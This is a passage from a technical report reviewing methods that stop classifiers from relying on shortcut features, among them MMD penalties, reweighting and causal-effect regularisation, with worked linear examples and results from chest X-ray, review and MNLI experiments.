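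The model that ignores Z has the same error in training and after the reversal on both kinds of data. Veitch and colleagues prove more generally that if a shift changes only the non-causal link between Y and Z and leaves the label proportions unchanged, the invariant predictor with the lowest error on the training distribution also has the lowest error of any invariant predictor after the shift. For causal data, they assume that the association is purely spurious and, under confounding, that the common cause simply adds to the effect of the core part. If the common cause could change how the core part affects the label, that relation might differ in every new setting, and no training data could reveal it.

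### Independence without invariance

The theorem's conditions are necessary for invariance but not sufficient, because they concern distributions, while invariance concerns each example. Suppose an anti-causal dataset has two core features, C₁ and C₂, each equal to the label plus independent noise of variance 1. A model outputs 0.5C₁ when Z is positive and 0.5C₂ when Z is negative. For any label, the outputs have the same distribution whatever Z is, so conditional independence holds exactly, but changing the sign of Z would change almost every prediction.

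If the model's output is independent of the shortcut given the label, its average error stays the same when only the correlation between label and shortcut changes, because the outputs for each label keep the same distribution. This conditional independence is not enough if the goal is for each person to get the same prediction whatever their sex or race.

Veitch and colleagues also point out that some values of Z may be missing from the training data, and that the graph may omit a common cause of Z and the input. In either case, a model can pass the test for independence while Z still affects its output.

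In Fawkes and Evans's two-coin example, the outcome is independent of Z, yet changing Z always changes it. They also prove that no set of independences alone limits how many predictions would change if Z changed. If a yes-or-no prediction is independent of Z and is "yes" 90% of the time, at most 20% of the predictions could change, but this limit exists because the predictions are lopsided, not because they are independent of Z.

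### Tests on text

Despite this gap, the penalties made classifiers less sensitive to the shortcut when Veitch and colleagues tested them on text. They fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to predict whether an Amazon clothing review gave a high rating. They chose Z at random for each review and showed its value by adding one of two suffixes to common words such as "the". They then resampled the reviews so that the label and the shortcut agreed only 30% of the time. Swapping the suffixes gave an exact counterfactual for every review.

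The data are anti-causal, so the conditional penalty should work better. At best, the swap changed 1.4% of predicted labels with the conditional penalty and 2.8% with the marginal one. The conditional penalty barely affected accuracy, but a marginal penalty strong enough to make the classifier stable also made it inaccurate.

Two further tests used the sentiment of real reviews, measured by star rating, as the shortcut. One task was to predict whether the product was tagged as clothing, which is anti-causal because the product affects the text. The other was to predict helpfulness votes, which is causal. The tests measured sensitivity by swapping positive adjectives for negative ones and vice versa, a rough counterfactual that leaves the rest of the review unchanged. On both tasks, the matching penalty made the classifier less sensitive. On the clothing task, the marginal penalty made it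 more sensitive than it was with no penalty. Judging by the running example, this may be because the model has to use sentiment in reverse to cancel the association that comes through the label.

The matching penalty also gave the best accuracy when the correlation changed, though it slightly reduced accuracy on data like the training data. Without a penalty, the helpfulness classifier did worse than chance once label and sentiment agreed 80% of the time instead of 30%.

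The last test used MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "not" appear far more often in contradictions. This task is also anti-causal, since annotators received a label and wrote a sentence to fit it. The conditional penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy and slightly lowered overall accuracy, while the marginal penalty improved neither. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the classifier gave every pair the same label, so worst-group accuracy fell to zero.

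### Reweighting the data first

Makar and colleagues also study anti-causal data, but they use a marginal penalty. It works because they first reweight the training data so that the label and the shortcut are independent. Each example receives the weight

u(y, z) = P(y)P(z) / P(y, z),

which is large for rare combinations. They minimise

Σ uᵢ × (loss on example i) + λ × weighted MMD²,

where the MMD compares the network's internal features for the two values of Z and uses the same weights.

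In their chest X-ray experiment, 30% of the training images showed pneumonia, and sex matched the diagnosis in the way described earlier for 90% of each sex. These proportions imply the following weights:

| Group | Share of training data | Weight | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with pneumonia | 22.5% | 0.33 | 7.5% |
| Women without pneumonia | 2.5% | 7 | 17.5% |
| Men with pneumonia | 7.5% | 3 | 22.5% |
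| Men without pneumonia | 67.5% | 0.78 | 52.5% |

After weighting, 30% of both sexes have pneumonia. The core part of the input is associated with Z only through the label, so this association disappears too. A marginal penalty then no longer discourages a model from using the core part, as it would without the weights. Makar and colleagues prove that, for linear classifiers, pushing an unweighted MMD to zero generally excludes the best invariant model. The marginal solution in the running example shows this bias.

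With unlimited data, the weights alone would be enough, since using Z doesn't improve a model's predictions once Z is unrelated to the label. The penalty helps when data is limited. Makar and colleagues compare two upper bounds on how far a linear classifier's performance on new data can fall short of its performance in training. With weight decay alone, the main term is proportional to √(B₁² + B₂²), where B₂ is the size of the input along the direction in which the two values of Z differ and B₁ is its size in all other directions. With an MMD of zero, only B₁ remains. If the shortcut dominates the image, so that B₂ is three times B₁, this part of the bound shrinks by a factor of about 3.2, as it would with ten times as much data. These are upper bounds, so the actual gain may be smaller.

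Reweighting requires overlap, meaning every combination of label and shortcut that would occur in balanced data must also occur in the training data. When Jabbour and colleagues made sex and diagnosis coincide perfectly, there were no healthy women to give more weight to. Near-violations are also a problem, because a few examples then receive most of the weight. In the running example every combination is possible, but the weights have infinite variance because the correlation is above 0.5, so estimates from a finite sample would be very unstable.

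The table gives AUROC on chest X-rays, with standard errors over five runs in brackets. Sex and diagnosis were unrelated in the shifted test data but had the same association in the unshifted test data as in the training data.

| Training method | Shifted | Unshifted |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay only | 0.62 (0.066) | 0.71 (0.063) |
| Weights, no MMD penalty | 0.69 (0.019) | 0.86 (0.010) |
| Marginal penalty, no weights | 0.70 (0.013) | 0.75 (0.033) |
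| Conditional penalty, no weights | 0.71 (0.024) | 0.73 (0.050) |
| Weights and marginal penalty | 0.75 (0.006) | 0.85 (0.007) |

The full method had the best result after the shift and lost almost nothing without it. The comparison with weight decay probably exaggerates the benefit, because a network that scored 0.71 on the unshifted data had not learned the shortcut well. A classifier that used only the patient's sex would have an AUROC of about 0.86 on those data. The comparison with weights alone is more informative, and it suggests that the penalty raised AUROC by 0.06 after the shift and lowered it by about 0.01 without the shift.

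The results on Waterbirds were similar, and weighting the penalty made the largest difference. The penalty also helped when the training data had no correlation between bird and background, as the bounds imply. That advantage disappeared when Makar and colleagues used the original background photographs, many of which did not clearly show land or water.

### Conditional penalties and small batches

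In theory, the conditional penalty also suits these X-rays, and it needs no weights. Yet it scored 0.71 after the shift, compared with 0.75 for the weighted marginal penalty. Makar and colleagues suspect the conditional penalty is harder to estimate. It splits each batch by label and then by shortcut, and MMD estimates vary most when one of the groups is tiny. With the proportions in the X-ray data, two-thirds of batches of 16 would contain no healthy women.

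They tested this explanation on Waterbirds by varying the batch size. With batches of 16, the conditional penalty was much less accurate than the weighted marginal one. Its AUROC also varied more between runs at every batch size. Veitch and colleagues used batches of 1,024 examples and balanced labels, which may explain why the conditional penalty worked well for them.

Larger batches are therefore one remedy. Reweighting with a marginal penalty is another, but it is safe only for some causal structures.

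### When reweighting and the penalty conflict

*Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) studied how balancing affects the rest of the causal graph. Balancing makes the label Y and the shortcut Z independent, either by weighting examples or by leaving out some from the larger groups. This is not always equivalent to deleting the link between Y and Z, because balancing can also change other dependences in the graph.

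Schrouff and colleagues tested anti-causal data with a purely spurious association. They trained networks to tell low digits from high ones, with the colour of a band of noise as the shortcut. Balancing the data raised accuracy on uncorrelated test images from 72% to 88%, and worst-group accuracy from 38% to 84%. Adding a conditional penalty made little further difference.

With confounding in the causal direction, balancing creates a new association between the core part and Z. In the confounded example above, C and Z are independent in the original data but have a correlation of −0.60 after reweighting. A marginal penalty therefore removes information about C when applied to the balanced data, although it works correctly on the original data. Schrouff and colleagues found this effect when predicting the helpfulness of Amazon reviews, where the shortcut was suffixes on common words. At similar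 penalty strengths, models trained on balanced data were less accurate than those trained on the original data, and moderate penalties made the models trained on balanced data less stable across correlations. For data like these, Schrouff and colleagues recommend the marginal penalty without balancing.

In two other variations on the digits, adding the conditional penalty to balancing helped once and hurt once. In the first, the colour of the noise depended on both the label and the shortcut, so it belonged to the mixed part. Balancing alone left worst-group accuracy at zero, and adding the penalty improved it markedly. In the second, a green cross was a second shortcut, correlated with both the label and the first shortcut. Balancing on the first shortcut left worst-group accuracy at 56%, and adding the penalty lowered it to chance. The penalty probably removed everything associated with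 the first shortcut and left the model to rely on the cross.

A penalty can do harm when the graph leaves out a variable. Schrouff and colleagues suspect that this happened on CelebA, where they trained models to predict blond hair and gender was the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy was 31% with ordinary training, 67% with balanced data and 15% with a conditional penalty on the original data.

### Several domains in place of shortcut labels

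Every penalty so far in this section has needed shortcut labels. A related line of work replaces them with data from several domains, such as hospitals or websites, where the link between label and shortcut varies from one domain to another. The penalty then uses the domain E in place of Z.

The causal structure matters here too. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, consider domains that differ only in the distribution of a hidden common cause of the label and the shortcut. They prove that only three families of graphs fit this description, and that each keeps something different constant across domains:

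- For anti-causal data, the distribution of the core part for each label stays the same.
- If the common cause affects the label directly, the distribution of the core part over the whole population stays the same.
- If the common cause affects the label only through the input, the distribution of the label given the core part stays the same.

Popular methods each enforce one of these conditions, which may be why none consistently beats ordinary training on real data. *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) proves that no algorithm with a single fixed constraint can work well for all shifts. The method proposed in the paper derives the constraint from the causal graph.

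Matched pairs remove the need to choose which dependence to penalise. Wang and Veitch prove that if someone can generate versions of each input with every possible value of Z and nothing else changed, then requiring the same representation for all versions of an input gives the best invariant predictor under all three causal structures.

Salaudeen and Koyejo (2024), in *Causally Inspired Regularization Enables Domain General Representations*, use a different consequence of the graph. In the anti-causal structure, and in the causal structure where the label affects the shortcut features, core and shortcut features are independent among examples with the same label. Their network learns two sets of features. One classifier, shared by all domains, uses only the first set. A separate classifier for each domain uses both sets, which encourages the second set to capture whatever helps in one domain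 but not in others. A penalty based on the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion discourages dependence between the two sets within each class. After training, the model uses only the first set and the shared classifier.

In a simulation with two domains, one core feature and one shortcut, ordinary training gave the core feature a weight of 0.29 and the shortcut 0.71. The new method gave them 1.01 and 0.06, close to the 1.04 and 0 of a regression on the core feature alone. The results on images were weaker. On coloured digits with two classes, a classifier that ignores colour can reach 75% accuracy in every domain. In the worst domain, the method scored 45%, which is below chance, while the alternatives scored about 10%. When Salaudeen and Koyejo used data from the test domain to choose the settings, its accuracy there rose to 66%. Without the separate classifiers, worst-domain accuracy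 fell from 45% to 28%.

If the causal graph is unknown, the data may help to choose it. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, measure how badly a network's features violate each of the three conditions, and penalise mainly the smallest violation. They reason that a useful model can satisfy the right condition, but would have to discard useful information to satisfy a wrong one. The method found the correct structure at least 95% of the time on simulated data with 5,000 examples, and in 75% to 95% of runs on data derived from published causal networks.

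The evidence that this improves predictions is less clear. On coloured digits, accuracy after a reversal was 45%, compared with 27% for ordinary training, but guessing would give 50%. A method with the correct condition built in reached only 10%, so choosing the right condition cannot explain the whole gain. Behnam and Wang also chose the penalty strength using accuracy on the test domain. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, their statistical test rejected all three conditions for every combination of training domains. When that happens, the method returns whichever of the three structures fits most closely.

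### When the shortcut affects something useful

Even with the right graph, full invariance can remove useful information. Veitch and colleagues give the example of an enthusiastic reviewer who writes a longer and more detailed review, which shoppers find more helpful. Sentiment affects the detail and the detail affects the label, so the detail belongs to the mixed part. A model that is invariant to sentiment cannot use this detail, even though it would help predict votes in any setting.

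In a simple anti-causal case, the label and shortcut are binary, and the input is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. Among examples with a label of 1, the input equals the shortcut, so an invariant predictor has to ignore the input and always give the same probability. But the label is always 1 when the input is 1, however the label and shortcut are correlated. If the two labels are equally common, a model can predict 1 with certainty when the input is 1 and give each label a probability of 1/2 otherwise. This model is never worse than the constant one, and it is better whenever some inputs are 1.

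If the association is purely spurious, this problem does not arise. Veitch and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on shifts and a form of overlap, the best invariant predictor then also has the lowest worst-case error over all the shifts they consider. In the running example, the model that ignores Z has a worst-case error of 0.5, which is lower than that of any other linear model.

An invariant predictor could lose all its predictive power when the shortcut feature Z affects every part of the input, as sex may in an X-ray. Fawkes and Evans prove that in almost all models with discrete variables, an invariant predictor can use only variables that Z does not affect, so if there are none, it must be constant. With continuous data, an invariant predictor can sometimes use inputs that Z affects. For example, if one input is the label Y plus Z plus noise and another is Z itself, their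 difference is invariant and still predicts Y. But this works only if the model can recover the effect of Z precisely enough to subtract it.

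## When the knowledge about the shortcut is partial or wrong

The penalties described so far require four things: knowing which feature is the shortcut, its value on each training example, the causal structure, and at least some examples that break the correlation. As the previous section showed, assuming the wrong causal structure can lead to a penalty that leaves the shortcut in place, and reweighting is impossible without examples that break the correlation. Errors in the shortcut labels mostly weaken a penalty. Uncertainty about which feature is the shortcut is more serious, because a penalty that also covers useful features can increase the model's reliance on the shortcut.

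### Noisy or missing shortcut labels

When a penalty on statistical dependence uses shortcut labels, random errors in those labels make the dependence look smaller than it is. Label errors do not affect a gradient penalty on an input column, because it does not use shortcut labels.

In the running example, one such penalty is λ times the squared slope of the output on the recorded shortcut, among examples with the same label. With accurate records the slope is b, so λ = 1 lowers b from 0.588 to 0.238, as before. If each recorded value is instead Z plus independent noise of variance v, the slope becomes

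0.36b / (0.36 + v),

where 0.36 is the variance of Z among examples with the same label. With v = 0.36, the recorded values still have a correlation of 0.86 with the true ones, but the slope is halved and the penalty is only a quarter as large. Setting λ = 1 then leaves b at 0.430, and the error after a reversal is 1.207 instead of 0.802. A larger λ can make up for this, because the slope is zero only when b is zero.

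Increasing λ does not correct errors in the weights used for reweighting. In the chest X-ray data of Makar and colleagues, 90% of women and 10% of men had pneumonia, and accurate weights bring both figures to 30%. If the records gave the wrong sex for a random 10% of patients, weights calculated from those records would bring the figures only to 72% for women and 20% for men. The same errors would weaken a conditional penalty. Three-quarters of the patients recorded as healthy women would be men, so among healthy patients the squared MMD between the recorded sexes would be only 6% of its true value.

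Errors related to the core feature are harder to deal with. Suppose the recorded value is Z − 0.1(C − Y), which is slightly too low whenever C is high for its label. Making the output independent of this record among examples with the same label requires b = 0.278a, so b settles at 0.135 instead of zero, however large λ is. Shortcut labels that a program infers from the input could easily have such errors. In the tweet data described earlier, for example, race was inferred from dialect, and the same words also express the sentiment the model has to predict.

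If some shortcut labels are missing at random, training can use every example for the label loss and only those with a shortcut label for the penalty. The penalty then has very few examples from the rare groups. If sex were recorded for 100 of the X-rays, only two or three of those would be of healthy women. If the chance of a missing shortcut label depends on both the diagnosis and the shortcut, the examples that have one are a selected sample, which can change which kind of independence the penalty should encourage.

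### Weighting features by the probability that they are causes

Sometimes nobody knows which features are shortcuts. Bahadori, Chalupka and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Regularization*, replace the yes-or-no judgement with a probability. Their penalty on a linear model with weights wᵢ is

λ Σ cᵢ|wᵢ|,

where cᵢ is the estimated probability that feature i does not cause the label. Hong and colleagues describe the method as dividing each squared weight by the probability that the feature is a cause, which is a different penalty. In the original, a certain cause has no penalty and a certain non-cause has a penalty of λ|wᵢ|. In the restated version, even a certain cause has a penalty, and the penalty on a non-cause has no upper limit.

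The probabilities come from a neural network that takes the joint distribution of one feature and the label as input. Bahadori and colleagues trained it on synthetic data from known causal structures, including hidden common causes. The method relies heavily on their assumption that the distribution of a cause is unrelated to the mechanism that turns the cause into its effect. In the running example, all variables are normal, so the joint distribution of a feature and the label depends only on their correlation, and no detector could tell a cause from an effect.

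They also analysed what happens when the detector is wrong, using squared weights and two uncorrelated features, of which only the first causes the label. Let ε be the probability that the detector assigns to the wrong answer for each feature. If the least-squares weights are β₁ and β₂, the penalised weights are

β₁ / (1 + λε) and β₂ / (1 + λ(1 − ε)).

With ε = 0, only the shortcut's weight shrinks. With ε = 0.5, the weights of the shortcut and the true cause shrink equally, as under ordinary weight decay, and with ε above 0.5 the true cause's weight shrinks more. The analysis leaves out the correlation between the true cause and the shortcut, which matters a great deal.

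Bahadori and colleagues tested the method on medical records with 17,081 different codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures. It predicted heart failure with an AUROC of 0.829, the same as an ordinary penalty on absolute weights. Keeping only the features that the detector rated more likely than not to be causes gave 0.728, a loss that the soft weights avoided. A clinician who did not know which method had chosen each code also judged more of the method's top codes to be plausible causes. But the test patients came from the same population as the training patients, so the results don't show whether the model would perform better under a distribution shift.

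A deeper problem is that a feature can fail to be a cause of the label without being a shortcut. In the running example, the core feature C is an effect of the label. A perfect detector would therefore penalise C as heavily as Z, and the squared version of the method would become ordinary weight decay.

### Matching an estimated causal effect

Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023), in *Causal Effect Regularization*, estimate how much each attribute affects the label and train the model to show the same effect. For an attribute with values 0 and 1, the effect t is the average change in the label if someone set the attribute to 1 instead of 0. The penalty for each attribute is

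λ E[(f(x) − f(x′) − t)²],

where x′ is the input x with that attribute changed. The method therefore needs edited inputs as well as attribute labels. Kumar and colleagues rotated images of digits, for example, and used a language model to rewrite tweets in another dialect.

They prove that the data identify the effect in two situations:

- The label depends only on the input, as when annotators see nothing but the text. Someone must also know how the input would change if the attribute changed.
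- The data record every attribute that affects the label, apart from causes unrelated to the recorded attributes.

A hidden common cause of the attribute and the label can make the effect impossible to identify, and the method has no guarantee for anti-causal data. The running example shows how it can fail there. Their estimators fit a model that predicts the label from the input and the attribute, then average the change in its prediction when the attribute changes and the input does not. In the running example this gives 0.588, the weight that ordinary training already puts on Z, although the true effect is zero. The penalty λ(b − 0.588)² is then zero from the start and changes nothing. For any other estimate t, the solution is

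b = (0.4 + λt) / (0.68 + λ),

which approaches t as λ grows. A strong penalty therefore copies the error in the estimate into the model.

The table gives Kumar and colleagues' estimates for attributes with no true effect, though for the tweets this is an assumption. The columns show how often the attribute agreed with the label or, in the synthetic text, with a common cause that makes the attribute and the label correlate.

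| Dataset and attribute | 50% | 70% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text, common cause recorded | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Synthetic text, common cause hidden | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Digits, rotation | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Tweets, race | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

The estimates were worst where the shortcut was strongest, which is where a penalty is most needed. Yet the trained models depended very little on these attributes. On all three kinds of data, changing the attribute usually moved the predicted probability less than it did with the other methods. Accuracy averaged over the groups was about the same as or better than with ordinary training. Even when Kumar and colleagues set the target effect to 1 on the synthetic text with 99% agreement, the model's actual effect stayed near zero.

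The paper suggests that the method may need only the right ranking of effects, and proves a version of this for a linear model in which each attribute has its own features and the penalty divides the size of each weight by the estimated effect. But the ranking was wrong in the synthetic text with a hidden common cause. At 99% agreement, the estimated effect was 0.70 for the shortcut and 0.29 for an attribute that affected the label.

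The printed formula suggests a simpler explanation. It uses the same target t whether the attribute changes from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1, although the sign should reverse. Let d be the model's effect on one example. If both changes are equally common, the penalty averages

½(d − t)² + ½(−d − t)² = d² + t²,

which is smallest at d = 0 for any t. If the experiments used the formula as printed, the penalty ignored the estimate and pushed every balanced attribute's effect towards zero. That would explain the robustness, but the method would then suppress real causes too.

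### Penalising features outside a causal graph

Bhasker, Kolbinger and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-CaRe*, describe their penalty as proportional to the gap between a feature's statistical and causal contributions to a prediction. The formula is

λ × (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢⱼ ∂f/∂xᵢⱼ| (1 − Aⱼ),

where i runs over the N examples and j over the features. The statistical contribution is the size of the feature's value times its gradient. The causal contribution enters only through Aⱼ, which is 1 or 0, so the method still makes a yes-or-no judgement about each feature. The penalty is also zero wherever a feature's value is zero, so with Z coded as 0 and 1 it would act only on examples where Z = 1.

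The Fast Causal Inference algorithm supplies A. It tests which variables are independent given others, then draws a graph that allows for hidden common causes. A feature gets Aⱼ = 1 if an edge connects it to the label with an arrowhead at the label. This includes features that only share a hidden cause with the label, which Bhasker and colleagues keep because these features improve accuracy. But a confounded shortcut also shares a hidden cause with the label, so even a correct graph can exempt it from the penalty.

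The simulated data included two causes of the label, a symptom caused by the label, and a shortcut that was informative only in the training data. Without the penalty, a small neural network had an F-score of 0.99 on the training data and 0.81 on the test data. With the penalty, it scored 0.89 and 0.81. The gap between training and test scores narrowed only because the training score fell.

The test score did not rise, because the penalty suppressed the symptom along with the shortcut. It did so because the symptom was an effect of the label. The symptom was still a core feature by this report's definition. It had the same relation to the label in both datasets, and its sign alone matched the label in 97.7% of cases, so a classifier using only the symptom would have scored about 0.98 on the test data.

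Bhasker and colleagues also predicted high blood pressure for 100 simulated patients. The score was 0.56 with a strong penalty (λ = 1) and 0.67 with a weak one (λ = 0.01), compared with 0.70 for a network with weight decay and early stopping. The strong penalty made the network rely mainly on the two true causes, but the test data contained no shift under which this would have improved the score.

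### Useful features that resemble the shortcut

Hong and colleagues study the effect of penalising useful features along with the shortcut. Their linear model has three kinds of input: known causes of the label, useful features that nobody has identified as causes, and shortcuts. The developer cannot tell the last two apart, so a general-purpose penalty applies to both.

The comparison covers five penalties. In the table, k stands for the weights on known causes, q for the weights on uncertain features, and w for all weights.

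| Penalty | Formula |
|---|---|
| Absolute values (L1) | Σ\|q\| |
| Squares (L2) | Σq² |
| Expert Yielded Estimates (EYE) | Σ\|q\| + √((Σ\|q\|)² + Σk²) |
| Causal | Σ w² / (probability of being a cause) |
| Causal effect | Σ w² / (size of estimated effect) |

Hong and colleagues left the causal penalty out of the experiments because the data for training its detector were not public and they expected the penalty to behave like the causal effect penalty.

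In the synthetic data, the label was a weighted sum of two known causes and two unidentified ones. When the shortcut was a combination of the known causes, every penalty removed the model's dependence on it, because the model could get the same information from the known causes, which the L1 and L2 penalties did not penalise. When the shortcut included the unidentified causes, or was the label plus noise, only the causal effect penalty worked.

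The L1 penalty even moved all the weight from the unidentified causes to the shortcut, because the shortcut combined them in the right proportions. With standardised inputs, a weight of 2.29 on the shortcut could replace weights of 1 and 2 on the two causes, which lowered the penalty from 3 to 2.29. A weak L2 penalty is smallest when the shortcut supplies about half of the two causes' contribution.

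For the causal effect penalty, Hong and colleagues set the effects by hand, at 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for everything else, which made the shortcut's penalty a thousand times as heavy. Its success shows that a penalty works when someone already knows the shortcut, at least in a linear model, but it is little evidence about how well the effects can be estimated. In a small neural network with the penalties on its first layer, the general-purpose penalties did not stop the network from relying on even the shortcut built from known causes.

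On real data, the results depended on how the shortcut was related to the other features. The penalties worked on coloured digits when the relationship between colour and label was reversed in the test data. On the MNLI sentence pairs, where negation words were again the shortcut, penalty strengths above 0.01 reduced reliance on negation but also made predictions worse. For length of stay in intensive care, the added shortcuts correlated so strongly with the outcome that they were hard to remove with the penalties.

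In the digit and sentence-pair tasks, the general-purpose penalties pushed the weights on unidentified features close to zero, but the weights on the shortcuts still varied widely. Hong and colleagues call this over-regularisation. The known features for both tasks came from networks trained on data without the shortcut, which developers usually don't have.

### A squared penalty can enlarge the shortcut's weight

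The rescaled example near the start of this report contradicted Hong and colleagues' claim that an L2 penalty can never enlarge the shortcut's weight. They make the same claim for the causal and causal effect penalties, and a simpler case shows where it fails. Let the core feature determine the label exactly, so that Y = C, and let C and Z have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Least squares gives C a weight of 1 and Z a weight of 0. With a penalty of 0.1(a² + b²), the equations are

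1.1a + 0.9b = 1  
0.9a + 1.1b = 0.9

and the solution is a = 0.725, b = 0.225. The penalty has created a dependence on the shortcut that was not there before. As the penalty strength increases, b rises to 0.313 at a strength of about 0.44, then slowly falls back towards zero.

This case satisfies the claim's assumptions, which are that the known and unidentified causes together include every cause of the label, and that the label is a linear function of those causes plus normal noise. Here C is an unidentified cause and the noise is zero, but adding independent noise to Y would not change the expected result. The assumptions do not limit the correlation between C and Z.

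The mistake is in the last step of the proof in their supplement, which rewrites the weights in terms of the principal directions of the data and then treats the coefficient of each direction as if it were the weight of a single feature. In the example, the principal directions are the sum and the difference of C and Z, and the least-squares weights (1, 0) equal 0.5 × (1, 1) + 0.5 × (1, −1). The penalty multiplies the first coefficient by 0.95 and the second by 0.5, because the data vary much less along the difference. Both coefficients shrink, as proved, but Z's weight is the first coefficient minus the second, so it grows from 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 to 0.475 − 0.25 = 0.225.

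One of Hong and colleagues' own experiments points the same way. They varied the correlation between the shortcut and an unidentified cause, and measured the squared error on test data where the shortcut was random:

| Correlation in training | No penalty | L2 penalty | Causal effect penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | 0.756 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.06 | 0.659 | 0.184 | 0.000 |
| 0.15 | 0.550 | 0.598 | 0.000 |
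| 0.24 | 0.437 | 1.019 | 0.000 |
| 0.41 | 0.240 | 1.480 | 0.000 |

From a correlation of about 0.15, the L2 penalty was worse than no penalty.

Giving the two features separate penalties λ(C) and λ(Z) shows where the harm comes from. In the example with Y = C, the weight on the shortcut is

b = 0.9λ(C) / [(1 + λ(C))(1 + λ(Z)) − 0.81].

If the penalty acts only on Z, so that λ(C) = 0, b stays at zero for any λ(Z). Any penalty on C makes b positive, and a larger λ(Z) can reduce b but never bring it to zero. The probability-weighted penalty of Bahadori and colleagues has the same problem, because uncertainty about the core feature puts some penalty on C even when the detector gives a high probability that Z is a shortcut. If the detector puts a 10% probability on the wrong answer for each feature, the squared version with λ = 1 gives λ(C) = 0.1 and λ(Z) = 0.9, and b is 0.070.

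### Exempting the core features

This makes a list of core features valuable, even an incomplete one. Wang, Shu and Culotta (2021), in *Enhancing Model Robustness and Fairness with Causality*, use separate penalties for core features, shortcuts and everything else:

(λ(c)/n(c)) Σ w² + (λ(s)/n(s)) Σ w² + (λ(r)/n(r)) Σ w².

Each sum runs over the weights of one group, and n is the number of features in that group.

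The models were logistic regressions trained to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Two students labelled words as either determining the sentiment, such as "boring", or merely correlating with it, such as "Spielberg", and agreed on 96% of the labels. The models were tested on ordinary reviews and on copies that people had minimally edited to reverse the sentiment. The table gives the models' accuracy in per cent.

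| Words with a penalty | Films, ordinary | Films, edited | Books, ordinary | Books, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All words equally | 84.5 | 56.7 | 85.3 | 41.2 |
| Only the marked shortcut words | 83.8 | 63.4 | 85.7 | 54.5 |
| All except a short list of core words | 82.1 | 65.8 | 84.3 | 55.7 |
| All except a long list of core words | 84.3 | 70.0 | 85.5 | 64.1 |

The short lists had 65 core words for films and 76 for books, and the long lists had 362 and 293. Penalising every word outside the long list worked better than penalising only the marked shortcuts, probably because the students had looked for shortcuts only among the words with the largest weights. Results were worse with the short list, which left out many useful words, so they were penalised too.

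A broad penalty is less useful when the shortcut is a single known column. Wang and colleagues also predicted law school admissions, with gender as the shortcut and test scores and grades as the core features. With an ordinary penalty, the model's admission rates for men and women who had actually been admitted differed by 10.2 percentage points. A strong penalty on gender reduced the gap to 2.3 points and lowered accuracy from 79.6% to 79.5%. Penalising everything except scores and grades left the gap at 10.0 points, but tuning had set the strength of that penalty to only 0.001, compared with 10 for the penalty on gender alone.

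## The cost in accuracy and the choice of penalty strength

A model that stops using the shortcut usually becomes less accurate on data like its training data, even when the penalty is of the right kind, targets the right feature and uses accurate shortcut labels. No training method can avoid part of this loss, because the model gives up real information. The rest comes from a wrong penalty, too little data or poor optimisation.

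### The price of ignoring the shortcut

Log loss, also called cross-entropy, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the true label. With only the core feature, the lowest log loss any model can reach is the conditional entropy H(Y | C), the uncertainty about the label that remains after seeing C. A model that also sees Z can reach H(Y | C, Z). Ignoring Z therefore costs at least

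H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, Z) = I(Y; Z | C).

This conditional mutual information is the information about the label that Z adds to C. *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (2014) proves that any measure of the benefit of extra information must take this form, up to a constant factor, if transforming the predicted quantity can never make the information more useful.

In the running example, the variance of the label is 0.5 given C and 0.2647 given both C and Z. For normal variables, ignoring Z raises the expected log loss by half the logarithm of the ratio of these variances, ½ ln(0.5 / 0.2647) = 0.318 nats. This increase depends heavily on the noise in C. If the variance of that noise falls from 1 to 0.1, the increase falls to 0.075 nats, and with a variance of 0.01 it is 0.009 nats. When C determines the label, Z adds no information and the increase is zero.

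The formula assumes that a model can determine Z exactly from its input. If the model can determine Z only partly from an image and the association is purely spurious, the loss in accuracy is smaller. If Z also affects a useful part of the input, as when enthusiasm makes a review more detailed, an invariant model can't use that part either, and the loss can be larger.

Accuracy can stay the same even when log loss rises. Suppose a label is 95% probable given C alone, and between 85% and 99% probable given both C and Z. A model then predicts the same label with or without Z, but the probability it assigns to that label is less precise without Z.

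### Why studies disagree about the trade-off

Some papers report that removing a shortcut lowers accuracy, and others report that it does not. Much of the disagreement arises because they measure accuracy on different data. Makar and colleagues call their MMD constraint a "free lunch", but their proof concerns the reweighted population, in which the label Y and the shortcut Z are independent. In that population, I(Y; Z | C) is zero however noisy the core part of the input, C, is. On the original, skewed data, removing the shortcut in their anti-causal setting loses nothing only if C leaves no uncertainty about Y that Z could reduce.

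*ZIN* (2022), which studies how to find features whose relation to the label is stable, treats a core feature that determines the label as an extreme case that noise should rule out in most data. In that case, removing the shortcut would not reduce accuracy, but ZIN's method would also fail. Adding the shortcut to the core feature would not change any loss, so the method could not use the losses to identify the shortcut.

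Removing a shortcut can reduce accuracy even when the other features fully determine the label. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) analyses noiseless linear models trained on too few examples to determine every weight. Among the weights that fit the data, training selects those with the smallest sum of squares. Suppose the label is c₁ + c₂, the shortcut is s = c₁ + 0.5c₂, and c₂ is always zero in the training data. Without the shortcut, the model learns weights of 1 on c₁ and 0 on c₂. With it, the model learns weights of 0.5 on c₁ and 0.5 on s, which gives c₂ an indirect weight of 0.25. If c₂ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 when the model is used, the mean squared error is 1 without the shortcut and 0.56 with it.

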